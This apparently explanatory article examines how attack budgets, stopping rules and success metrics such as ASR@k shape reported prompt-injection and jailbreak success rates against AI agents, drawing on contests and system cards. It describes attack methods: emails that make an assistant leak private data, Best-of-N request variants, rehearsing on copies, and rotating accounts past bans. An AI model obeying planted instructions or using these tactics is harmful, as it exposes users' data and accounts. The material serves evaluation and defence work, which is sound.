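# Stopping rules and search budgets in adversarial evaluation of AI agents

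## What an adversarial test of an agent measures

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a browser, an email account or a code shell, over several steps. In an adversarial evaluation, a tester attacks an agent and reports how often the attacks work, usually as a percentage called the attack success rate. AI companies, government institutes and academic groups publish such figures. The figure depends on the agent, but also on how many attacks the tester made, how long each one could go on, and what made the tester stop.

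Most of these attacks are either jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model does something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page or a code comment, so that the agent serves the outsider instead of its user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adds that jailbreaks mostly aim at publicly harmful content, while injections mostly aim at a particular person's data, files and accounts. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls prompt injection against agents "agent hijacking". CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* traces the weakness to developers combining trusted instructions and untrusted data into one input without clearly separating them.

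### The email assistant

Suppose an office worker asks an email assistant to summarise the ten newest messages in the inbox. One is from a stranger and contains instructions meant to make the assistant forward a private message, such as one containing a profit forecast, to an outside address. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest built around almost exactly this case. The 839 participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant, and at the hardest level an email had to make the assistant send out a profit figure from someone else's message.

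A scenario consists of the user's task (summarise the inbox), the attacker's goal (get the private message out) and a criterion of success. The judge applies the criterion, and can be a program, another language model or a person. For the email assistant, a short program can do this by searching the log for a call to the send-mail tool that contains the attacker's address and the private text.

The number of successes in a test depends heavily on the exact criterion for success. In the main phase of their contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues counted about 371,000 submitted emails. About 7,200 of them got past the defences and made the assistant call the send tool, but only about 3,000 of those calls had both the right address and the right content. Counting every such call as a success would have more than doubled the total.

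A program cannot judge some criteria. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which an attack usually had to do its damage and leave no trace in the agent's final reply to the user. A program checked the agent's actions, and a language model scored the reply from 0 to 10 against criteria such as concealment, with 7 as the threshold. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges. Either judge can err, and an error can end a run early or prolong it.

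In a test, the attacker is the tester or a program the tester has set up. The attacker sends the email, observes what the assistant does, gets a verdict from the judge, and then either tries again or stops. Nasr and colleagues describe most successful attacks on language models as an optimisation loop of this kind, whether a person, a search algorithm or a second language model proposes each attempt. Tests differ in how much the attacker observes. Participants in the contest by Abdelnabi and colleagues never saw the assistant's output and learned only which parts of the goal each email had met, while those in the contest by Dziemian and colleagues read the agent's response.

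### Attempts, turns, runs and campaigns

An attempt is one attack on a scenario from a fresh session. The tester plants an email, starts the assistant with an empty context, and lets it work through the inbox. A turn is one exchange inside an attempt, with the earlier exchanges still in the agent's context. If the assistant answers the stranger's email with a question and the stranger writes back, that reply opens a second turn of the same attempt. If the tester instead wipes the session and plants a reworded email, a new attempt begins. The assistant's context then contains nothing from the old attempt, but the attacker may remember it. An adaptive attacker changes later attempts or turns based on earlier responses.

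A run is all the attempts on one scenario, ending when one succeeds or the budget runs out. Testers rarely judge an assistant only on whether an attacker can make it forward private mail, so they add scenarios in which the attacker wants it to delete a calendar entry or upload a file. A campaign is the set of runs used to reach one verdict about the assistant.

Limits enter at three places:

- **Attempts per scenario.** The tester might allow 100 planted emails before giving up on the private message.
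- **Turns per attempt.** The tester might let the stranger and the assistant exchange five messages before closing the session. This is the turn limit.
- **The stopping rule.** The tester might end a run at the first forwarded message, or use up all 100 attempts regardless. Attempts and whole campaigns need a rule for ending as well.

The limits on attempts per scenario and turns per attempt multiply. A campaign of 40 scenarios, with 100 attempts per scenario and five turns per attempt, can take up to 20,000 exchanges. With ten attempts and one turn, it takes at most 400. Testers would call the result of either campaign an attack success rate.

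Published tests limit attackers in very different ways. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, allow up to 15 attempts per run and stop at the first success. Dziemian and colleagues allowed one turn per attempt and let participants choose their targets throughout a three-week contest, so some scenarios received far more attacks than others. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, study multi-turn attacks and treat the number of attack turns as a setting.

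Like the limits, the vocabulary varies between papers. "Round", "step" and "query" each have several meanings, so a reader has to find out what a paper counts before comparing its numbers with another paper's.

| Work | Word | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | round | one attempt, in a fresh session |
| Jain and colleagues | battle | one run of up to 15 attempts |
| Dziemian and colleagues | round | tool calls and their results inside a single turn |
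| Dziemian and colleagues | chat | one attempt, before any automated judging |
| Dziemian and colleagues | submission | an attack the participant sends to the judges |
| Jiang and colleagues | step | one turn: instruction, action, observation, response |
| Nasr and colleagues | step | one iteration of an attack algorithm, which may take many queries |

An attack can send many more queries than it takes steps. Nasr and colleagues mention GCG, a well-known automated attack that takes 500 steps and sends 512 queries to the target model in each, for a total of 256,000. Someone who reads "500 steps" as 500 tries underestimates the number of queries by a factor of 512.

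### One agent at 1% and at 63%

The per-attempt success rate is the share of single attempts that succeed. ASR@k, the attack success rate at k, is the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Both are called "attack success rate", and they can differ greatly for the same agent.

Say the email assistant forwards the private message in a fraction p of attempts. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

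ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, ten attempts give about a 10% chance that the message gets out. A hundred attempts give 1 − 0.99^100, about 63%, and 500 give more than 99%. A tester can therefore honestly report this assistant's risk as 1%, for a stranger who writes once, or as 63%, for one who writes a hundred times. Since emails cost almost nothing to send, it seems more sensible to plan for the second stranger, though a mail provider that blocks senders after a few suspicious messages could change that.

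The same arithmetic shows that a test can reveal little about rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Real tests often break both assumptions. CAISI repeated attacks on five injection tasks 25 times each, against an agent built on a Claude model from October 2024. The average success rate rose from 57% on a single attempt to 80% after 25. The formula would predict practically 100%, because the 57% average hides the differences between scenarios. The 23-point rise is still large, and a report that gives only the single-attempt rate leaves it out. CAISI notes that many evaluation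 frameworks score each attack on one attempt.

Newer models show the gap too. Jain and colleagues set three attacking models against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in simulated agent tasks without live tools. When they counted only the first attempt of each run, the attackers succeeded in 0%, 0% and 1.0% of runs. Over 15 attempts they succeeded in 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. The attackers were adaptive, so the attempts were not independent and the formula does not strictly apply. (Their ASR@15 is also a share of runs, with several runs per scenario, where the definition above counts each scenario once.)

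Contest data can yield more than two success rates. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues had 271,588 attempts. Participants submitted 67,634 of these to the judges, and 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues divide by all attempts, which gives rates between 0.5% and 8.5% depending on the model. Any success that a participant failed to notice and never submitted would have lowered the rates per attempt slightly. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that each of the 13 models in the same contest was successfully attacked at least once, so the share of models successfully attacked was 100%.

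Another reason Abdelnabi and colleagues distrust the per-attempt rate in contests is that it mixes a target's difficulty with the effort people spent on it. A team may fail hundreds of times on one target, find an attack that works, and then reuse it to beat the next target almost at once. The researchers prefer the share of teams that eventually solved a target out of those that tried. Fewer than 1% of all emails in the main phase succeeded, but 60% of the teams that tried one of the hardest-level targets, a GPT-4o-mini assistant behind a text classifier that screened for injections, eventually got through. When the organisers combined all their defences, the share fell to 17%.

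Teams sent an average of 89 failed emails before their first success against the text classifier, and 506 where a second language model screened the mail. These averages cover only the teams that succeeded, so they probably understate the effort a typical team would need.

### The precedent in image classifiers

Researchers who test image classifiers ran into this problem years earlier, when some defences looked strong because the attacks stopped too soon. These attacks search in many small steps for a slight change to an image that makes the classifier mislabel it, often from several random starting points, called restarts. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) attacked a defended classifier of handwritten digits. It got 39.0% of images right after one restart and 5.0% after 10,000 restarts of the same attack. In *Evaluating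 and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) found that accuracy under a related defence dropped significantly when they raised the number of steps from 20 to 100. With up to 1,000 steps, they reduced it to 0.6%. The defence's developers had reported 27.9%, but they replied that their figure came from different, unreleased models.

Carlini and colleagues turned such experiences into a check in which the tester doubles the number of steps and sees whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, the first test was too short. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later ran one fixed set of four attacks on 49 defended classifiers and measured lower accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, by more than ten percentage points in 13. They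 blame badly chosen step sizes, an unsuitable objective and too little variety among the attacks, not just too few steps, and they call the number of iterations a misleading measure of an attack's strength. A tester who sends the email assistant a hundred near-copies of one message is also trying too little variety, even if a hundred attempts looks like a large budget.

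## Choosing an attack budget that matches the attacker

An attack budget is a limit on the attempts, turns, tokens, money or hours an attacker may use. A hundred attempts on the email assistant may be far too many or far too few, depending on what the tester wants to conclude. The tester can derive the budget from the claim the test has to support, if that claim specifies an attacker, a goal, a period and a tolerable risk. One such claim is that a stranger who writes to the assistant for a week has less than a 5% chance of extracting the private message. The claim that the assistant "resists prompt injection" is too vague to determine a budget.

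Suppose the mail provider delivers at most 20 messages a day from one sender. The budget for this scenario is then 140 attempts, the most the stranger can make in a week. If the attempts are independent, the claim that the stranger has less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once that week implies a success rate per attempt below 1 − 0.95^(1/140), which is about 0.037%, or one in 2,700. Ten failed attempts are far too few to show that the rate is that low.

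### Retries, planted pages and banned accounts

A user who wants to jailbreak a model can often keep trying, rewording the request after each response, and usually needs only one success. Patience or money limits the number of attempts, so the tester has to decide how much of either is plausible. Someone who sends one request a minute for an eight-hour day makes 480 attempts. The simulated attacker should also adapt to the model's responses, as a real user would.

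An outsider who plants instructions in a web page writes the text once and may never find out which agents obeyed it. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), which reports the model's test results, Anthropic points out that one such text can compromise any agent that processes it, without the attacker having to target particular users. A realistic test would therefore run the same text many times, in fresh sessions and with different user tasks, instead of letting the attacker rewrite it after every failure.

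But an outsider who can buy access to the same model can practise first by building a rough copy of the agent, trying a thousand texts on it, and publishing only the best one. The budget then includes both rehearsals on the copy and live attempts on the real target, and a test that counts only the live attempts underestimates the attacker. Rehearsing on a different model can also work, because some attacks transfer between models. The security firm Gray Swan built the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark with Anthropic and others as a successor to the contest by Dziemian and colleagues. It consists of 1,130 attacks that had transferred well between models, so it is a reasonable stand-in for an attacker with plenty of practice and few live attempts.

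Some attackers lose their account after a few failures. If the provider bans a sender after five failed attempts and each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker with one account has a 4.9% chance of succeeding. With 20 accounts, the attacker gets 100 attempts and a 63% chance, the same as someone who makes 100 attempts without being banned. The budget therefore depends on how many accounts one person can open, which phone verification and payment card requirements affect more than the model does.

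Providers also miss some failures. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban. Each attempt ends in success with probability p or in a ban with probability (1 − p)d, and otherwise the attacker goes again. The chance that an account succeeds before its ban is therefore:

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p) and the provider catches 20% of failed attempts (d) and bans the accounts responsible, each account has a 4.8% chance of succeeding before it is banned. If the provider catches only 2% of failures, that chance rises to 34%. Testing the model alone does not measure d, so a tester who uses bans to justify a small budget needs separate evidence that the bans happen.

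### From exposure to expected successes

For the planted page, the number of readers matters more than the number of texts. Suppose 100,000 agents read the page in a month and the text works on one read in 10,000. The expected number of successes is the rate times the exposure:

100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10

If the reads are independent, the chance that at least one agent obeys is above 99.99%. A tester who runs 100 attempts against the same agent has only a 1% chance of seeing it obey. With 10,000 attempts the chance rises to 63%, so more than a third of such tests would still find nothing.

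An operator who would accept one successful attack a month at this exposure needs an attack success rate of at most one in 100,000. Few testers can run enough attempts to measure a rate that low directly, so they have to extrapolate from smaller budgets.

When an operator multiplies an attack success rate by exposure to estimate the number of successful attacks, both must be measured in the same unit. In the browser tests for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic divided the successes by the number of injections the model actually viewed, because an agent may never open the page that contains one. If only one task in 50 leads to a poisoned page, an operator who multiplies that rate by the number of tasks users start will overestimate the successes by a factor of 50.

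An expected value of ten successes for a text picked at random can also describe two different situations. In the first, every text an attacker might write works on one read in 10,000. In the second, one text in 10,000 works on every read and the others never work. In that second situation, a random text has a 99.99% chance of hijacking no agents and a 0.01% chance of hijacking all 100,000, and an attacker who rehearses 10,000 texts has a 63% chance of finding one that works every time. Real agents probably fall somewhere between these extremes, and a tester can estimate where by repeating each successful text and recording how often it works again.

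### What each unit of budget counts

Attempts are the usual unit for an attack budget, since a program can count them and the formula for ASR@k uses them directly. But a count of attempts doesn't measure how good the attacker is. Anthropic used Shade, an automated adaptive attacker from Gray Swan, to test models that operate a computer through its graphical interface. With 200 attempts per scenario, an early version of Shade never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts. Anthropic then worked with Gray Swan on a stronger attacker, which also had 200 attempts and succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios against the same model in the same setting.

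**Turns** measure the length of a conversation, which can greatly affect how often attacks succeed. According to VentureBeat, the testing firm Promptfoo jailbroke GPT-5.2 in 4.3% of cases at baseline and in 78.5% with multi-turn scenarios. But an agent may answer a question in one turn and read 30 files and run a program in another, so five turns with a coding agent can give an attacker many more openings than five turns of chat.

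Tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, are a better measure of the computing involved. But in an agent test, most of the tokens may come from the agent's own documents and tool results. A long inbox then uses up a token budget faster than a short one without giving the attacker any extra chances.

Setting the budget in **money** lets a tester plan. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, an attempt in which the agent reads 20,000 tokens and writes 1,000 costs 20 cents. A campaign of 40 scenarios with 200 attempts each costs $1,600, and 100,000 attempts cost $20,000, before any charges for the attacking model and the judge. The tester's costs may bear little relation to the attacker's. A jailbreaker pays for every attempt, but when an agent reads a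 planted page, the victim pays for the tokens. Prices also change (Anthropic charges less for these two models than for the versions before them), so a fixed sum buys a different number of attempts each year.

**Expert hours** are a suitable budget unit when people do the testing, because a tester may think for an hour between two attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how long its testers need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests since November 2023. Over that period, the time needed rose from minutes to several hours, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a summary of a talk by AISI's Xander Davies, reports a rise from 10 minutes to seven hours within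 six months for some models. It also reports five hours for biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI's testers eventually got past every system, so a yes-or-no verdict would have rated all of them the same.

How much an attacker can do in an hour depends on their skill and tools. What an AISI specialist with good tools does in seven hours might take a newcomer months. Hours also measure the time needed to find a jailbreak, not the time needed to use it. If the specialist posts it online, the next person needs only a few minutes. Total hours across many testers are even harder to interpret. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 described more than 5,000 hours of attacks by over 400 outside testers, as VentureBeat noted. That averages about 12 hours per person, so the total doesn't show what one expert could do in 500 hours.

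### Budgets in published tests

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures by number of attempts. Its card for Opus 4.5 used the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, a set of attacks Gray Swan collected from expert testers, and gave attack success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports these as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic kept the same three budgets on ART and also gave results with Shade at 1 and 200 attempts. For Opus 5, it replaced ART with the IPI benchmark and gave results at up to 15 attempts. In the Shade and browser rows below, the models used extended thinking and had no extra protection around them unless the row mentions safeguards.

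| Publisher and model | Test | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Claude model of October 2024 | Injection, 5 tasks | 25 | 57% | 80% (average over tasks) |
| The Decoder, on Opus 4.5 | ART, tool use | 100 | 4.7% | 63% |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | Shade, coding | 200 | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | Shade, graphical interface | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% |
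| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 9.7% | 57.1% |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | Browser, 389 scenarios | 10 | 0.29% | 2.06% |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 | IPI, 28 scenarios | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Anthropic, on GPT-5.6 Sol | IPI, 28 scenarios | 15 | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 | Shade, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Anthropic, Opus 5 | Shade, graphical interface | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
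| Anthropic, Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |

The two Shade tests of Opus 5 have almost the same success rate per attempt and the same budget per scenario, but the attacker broke a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the 14 in the graphical interface. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts in the graphical interface succeeded, all in that one scenario, where the attacker got through about 7% of the time. Evaluators can use extra attempts to learn more about the scenarios already in the test, but they need extra scenarios to find out whether other tasks are weaker. The same 2,800 attempts could have covered 140 scenarios with 20 attempts each. At a 7% success rate, 20 attempts would still have found that weakness about three times in four.

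The rise in the table from 0% for Opus 4.6 to 13 of 40 scenarios for Opus 5 does not show that Opus 5 is worse at coding security, because Gray Swan keeps improving Shade, and the attacker that Opus 5 faced had already practised on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models. The success criterion can also change. The figure for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts on ART was originally 63%, but Anthropic later gave 16.5%, after dropping the attacks that came directly from a malicious user and correcting grading errors with Gray Swan.

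Safeguards around the model also change the results, so evaluators have to specify whether a claim concerns the bare model or the product. Anthropic repeated the browser test of Opus 5 with its strongest safeguards, which screen what the agent reads and block dangerous actions. The attacker had ten attempts at each of the 129 scenarios and succeeded in none. This result supports a claim about products that include those safeguards, against an attacker with about ten tries, but not a claim about agents that developers build on the model without them.

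OpenAI has mostly reported averages. VentureBeat's comparison of the companies' documents found that OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes an August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 card. In OpenAI's indirect injection tests, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, the most capable version, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. On the IPI benchmark at 15 attempts, Anthropic got the opposite order: 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. A buyer who saw only the averages would have picked Luna, the version that did worst in Anthropic's test. The attacks differed as well as the budgets, so the reversal can't be attributed to the number of attempts alone.

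Google's launch documents for Gemini 3 described increased resistance to prompt injection but gave no absolute success rate, according to VentureBeat. Buyers therefore had no attack budget to compare with their own threat model.

### The case for small fixed budgets

Many testers still give the attacker only one or ten attempts, partly because small tests cost less. At current prices of 20 cents an attempt, running all 1,130 IPI attacks once would cost about $230, and the 8,000 attempts in the coding test would cost $1,600. Neither sum matters much to a large company. Cost matters more when people write the attacks or judge the results, or when a university group wants to test a dozen agents.

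Repeatability is a stronger reason to use a fixed set of attacks. A tester can run the same attacks on every new model, and another laboratory can check the result. An adaptive attacker writes different attacks each time, so a change in the success rate may come from the attacker instead of the agent. Anthropic says it moved to the IPI benchmark partly because the benchmark gives more signal at low attempt counts.

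Some attackers do get only a few tries. Anthropic calls the threat model behind its adaptive tests "deliberately permissive", because the attacker practises on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually do not know the details of their target, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Anthropic adds that in the tests behind the 78.6% figure for Opus 4.6, the agent could always find the planted instructions and the scenarios were simpler than real work, so success rates in actual use would probably be lower. The 78.6% is therefore not an estimate of a company's chance of a breach.

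Limiting live attempts often does not constrain the attacker. An attacker whose account is banned can open another, and a rate limit on senders does not stop thousands of agents from visiting the same malicious web page on behalf of different users. Neither measure prevents an attacker from practicing on a copy of the agent. Even when attackers cannot retry, an attack with a tiny success rate can still succeed regularly if it reaches enough agents.

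Small budgets can also exaggerate differences between agents. In the graphical-interface test, Anthropic found that single attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 41.8% of the time with extended thinking and 19.0% without it. After 200 attempts, the attacker had broken 92.9% of scenarios in both settings, so turning thinking off would have made no measurable difference against a persistent attacker.

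Fixed sets of attacks also become less informative over time. Anthropic retired ART because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and it warns that a model can do well against known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones.

The case for small budgets seems convincing for tracking an agent from one release to the next, but much less so for a claim about what a determined attacker can do. A tester who believes the real attacker gets only five live attempts can still run a demanding test by letting the attacker rehearse a few thousand times on a copy of the email assistant before sending five emails to the real one. The tester can then publish both numbers with the result.

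## How success grows with repeated attempts

The simplest attacker to analyse makes many attempts on a scenario without learning from them. It might write 100 emails in advance and send them all to the email assistant without looking at the responses. ASR@k cannot fall as k grows, but how fast it rises depends on how much the scenarios differ in difficulty and how much the attempts differ from one another. Attackers who learn from their failures usually need fewer attempts.

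### Ten thousand versions of one request

The best-known measurement of this growth comes from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024), which tested models that developers have since replaced. A program randomly changed the spelling and capitalisation of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. It sent a model up to 10,000 versions of each request, stopping when a second language model judged a response harmful. It generated each version regardless of the results of earlier ones.

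Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with one of the 159 requests (0.6%) when asked each one once in plain words. With 100 versions of each request, the attack succeeded on 41% of them, and with 10,000 versions it succeeded on 78%. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 89% with 10,000 versions. A test of GPT-4o with 100 versions per request cost $9, and the attack succeeded on half of the requests.

Most of the gain from repeated attempts came from changing the text of the request. After 500 attempts per request, the varied versions had succeeded on 68% of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 56% against GPT-4o. Those rates were about 3.5 times (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 22 times (GPT-4o) as high as the rates from sending the unchanged request 500 times.

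Luck also contributed to these successes. When Hughes and colleagues sent each successful version another 100 times, it worked about 30% of the time on average (46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro). An attacker who rehearses on a copy of an agent and publishes the first text that works, without testing its reliability, should therefore expect it to fail on many later reads.

Agents released in 2026 start from much lower rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results on an enlarged IPI benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% at one attempt, 0.7% at ten and 1.0% at 15. For Opus 5 it was 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%, and for Fable 5 it was 0.6%, 4.9% and 6.5%. Among other developers' models, the lowest rate at 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

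When the success rate per attempt is this low, 15 equally promising attempts should succeed almost 15 times as often as one. For Opus 5 and Fable 5, the success rate rose only eleven- or twelvefold. The shortfall is small at 15 attempts but becomes very large at bigger budgets.

### Scenarios of unequal difficulty

If the 159 requests had all been equally hard, a success rate of 41% after 100 attempts would imply a rate of 0.53% per attempt. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k would then give 93% after 500 attempts and more than 99% after 1,000. Hughes and colleagues measured 68% after 500 and 78% after 10,000.

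The formula applies to each scenario separately, with that scenario's own success rate. For n scenarios with rates p₁ to pₙ, ASR@k is the average of the separate results:

ASR@k = (1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

Attacks succeed on the easy scenarios within the first few attempts. Further successes on those scenarios don't raise ASR@k, so any later growth has to come from the hard ones.

Suppose half the scenarios in a test of the email assistant are impossible for the attacker (p = 0) and the other half have p = 0.02. In each scenario in the second half, the attacker succeeds at least once in 100 attempts with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. ASR@100 across all scenarios is therefore about 43%, and no number of attempts can raise the overall success rate above 50%. A tester who knew only the average success rate per attempt, which is 1%, would predict an ASR@100 of 63%.

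Four sets of scenarios with the same 1% average show how much the spread matters:

| Success rates per attempt | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scenarios at 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Half at 2%, half at 0 | 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| One in ten at 10%, the rest at 0 | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| One in a hundred at 100%, the rest at 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

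For a given average success rate per attempt, ASR@k is highest when all cases are equally difficult. This follows from Jensen's inequality because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, so the average chance of k failures is at least as high as the chance of k failures at the average rate. Putting the average rate into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k therefore gives an upper bound on ASR@k for an attacker who doesn't learn, and the bound is often very loose.

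Difficulty can also vary by factors of thousands. If a quarter of the scenarios have a success rate of 10% per attempt, a quarter 1%, a quarter 0.1% and a quarter 0.01%, ASR@k is 19% at ten attempts, 43% at 100, 68% at 1,000 and 91% at 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the budget adds roughly 25 percentage points, because attacks then succeed in most of the next-hardest group. The slow rise on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 41% to 78% over two tenfold increases, looks much more like this than like the curve for equally difficult scenarios.

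Hughes and colleagues found direct evidence that some requests are harder than others. They ranked the requests by the number of attempts each one took and compared the rankings between models. The correlations were mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. A model with a defence called circuit breaking had correlations of only 0.3 to 0.5 with the others. So a tester can often guess which requests will take the most attempts on a new model, but a new kind of defence may change the order.

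The five injection tasks that CAISI repeated 25 times in January 2025 also differed in difficulty. They ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger, through downloading and running a malicious program, to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom note. In a scenario with a 10% success rate per attempt, at least one of 25 attempts would succeed 93% of the time, so the fifth of scenarios in which every attempt failed probably had much lower success rates. These scenarios may also matter most. CAISI points out that the data theft task had a low success rate but would do far more damage than a harmless email.

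Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, so the results can be compared with the formula. The models below used extended thinking, without Anthropic's extra defences against prompt injection.

| Model and test | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt | ASR@k if all scenarios were equal | Scenarios with a success |
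|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 2.68% | 99.6% | 27 of 40 (68%) |
| Sonnet 5, coding | 200 | 0.3% | 45% | 7 of 40 (18%) |
| Fable 5, browser | 10 | 6.04% | 46% | 18 of 110 (16%) |
| Fable 5.1, browser | 10 | 2.64% | 23% | 10 of 110 (9%) |
| Opus 5, browser | 10 | 2.09% | 19% | 7 of 110 (6%) |

In the browser test, the formula overestimates the share of broken scenarios by a factor of between two and a half and three. (Opus 5 did worse in this coding test than in the one in its own system card. A likely reason is that the new test let a safety classifier redirect requests to Opus 4.8, an older model, which answered 57% of them.)

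### The average attempt and the persistent attacker

Developers of defences often report the share of attack attempts they stop. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, show that this share can be a poor measure of protection against an attacker who keeps trying. They tested small open models with 100 harmful requests, making 100 attempts at each, and compared two defences on Gemma-2-9B. SAGE wraps the user's request in an instruction to assess whether the request is harmful before answering. Llama Guard 3 is a separate model that reads the request first and blocks it if it looks harmful.

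Against SAGE, 99.8% of attempts failed, compared with 95.6% against the filter. But within 100 attempts, the attacker succeeded on 12 requests against SAGE and 10 against the filter.

The mismatch comes from how the successful attempts were spread across requests. About 23 of the 10,000 attempts against SAGE succeeded, spread over 12 requests, or roughly two each. About 444 succeeded against the filter, but on only ten requests, or roughly 44 each. An attacker who needs one harmful answer per request gains nothing from the other 43. A sample of 100 requests is too small to show that SAGE is the weaker defence, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, but its 19-fold advantage per attempt made almost no difference to an attacker who could try each request 100 times.

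The two defences also respond differently to repeated attempts. With SAGE, the model under attack makes the safety decision while it writes its answer, and because that writing is partly random, the decision can change from one attempt to the next. The filter nearly always gives the same text the same verdict. Zhang and colleagues put the filter in front of another model, Llama-3.1-8B, and sent one fixed text per request 100 times. Ten requests passed every time, 86 never passed and four gave mixed results.

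Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by lowering the temperature of the model under attack from one to zero, which removes the randomness from its choice of words so that it always picks the most likely one. On Gemma, the number of requests broken fell from 12 to zero under SAGE, but only from 97 to 74 without any defence. They conclude that a separate model should do the screening, with no randomness in its verdict, though they did not measure the extra cost or how many harmless requests such a system would refuse.

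Another defence, SemanticSmooth, rewrites each request in several ways and takes a vote on the responses. On Llama-3.1-8B it reduced the attack success rate per attempt from 50% to 33%, which would look like a substantial improvement in a single-attempt test. But the number of requests for which at least one of 100 attempts succeeded fell only from 95 to 93.

The share of scenarios broken can hide differences too. Gray Swan's newest version of Shade, with 200 attempts per scenario, broke all 40 coding scenarios for both Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 when they ran without extended thinking, so ASR@200 was 100% for both. But it succeeded in 85% of attempts against Opus 5 and 40% against Sonnet 5, so an attacker with a single live attempt would have a much better chance against Opus 5. The average over attempts is also the right figure for estimating how many of 100,000 agents will obey a planted page.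 Testers can compute both figures from the same log, so there is little reason to publish only one.

Both figures become unreliable when successes are very rare. In Anthropic's graphical-interface test, five of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, all in one scenario, and two succeeded against Fable 5.1, in two different scenarios. Attacks on Fable 5.1 therefore succeeded less often per attempt but in more scenarios. Anthropic attributes the per-attempt difference to noise, and the difference of one scenario is no more reliable for ranking the models.

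### A hundred copies of one attempt

All of this assumes that the attempts differ. The difference can come from the text the attacker sends or from randomness in the agent and its defences. If the tester sends the email assistant the same message 100 times with the temperature at zero, the hundredth attempt is practically a copy of the first. ASR@100 then equals ASR@1, and the tester may believe that the assistant withstood 100 attempts when it withstood one.

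Zhang and colleagues found this mistake in their own experiments. One of their two attacks used a fixed template, so it produced only one text per request, and they had set the target model to temperature zero with a fixed random seed. The 100 responses therefore differed only because of tiny numerical variations in the software that served the model. Nobody could have spotted the problem by reading the responses, since each was a real answer from the model. The mistake invalidated the figures for 100 attempts but not the success rates per attempt. The researchers raised the temperature to one for both attacks and reran the whole experiment.

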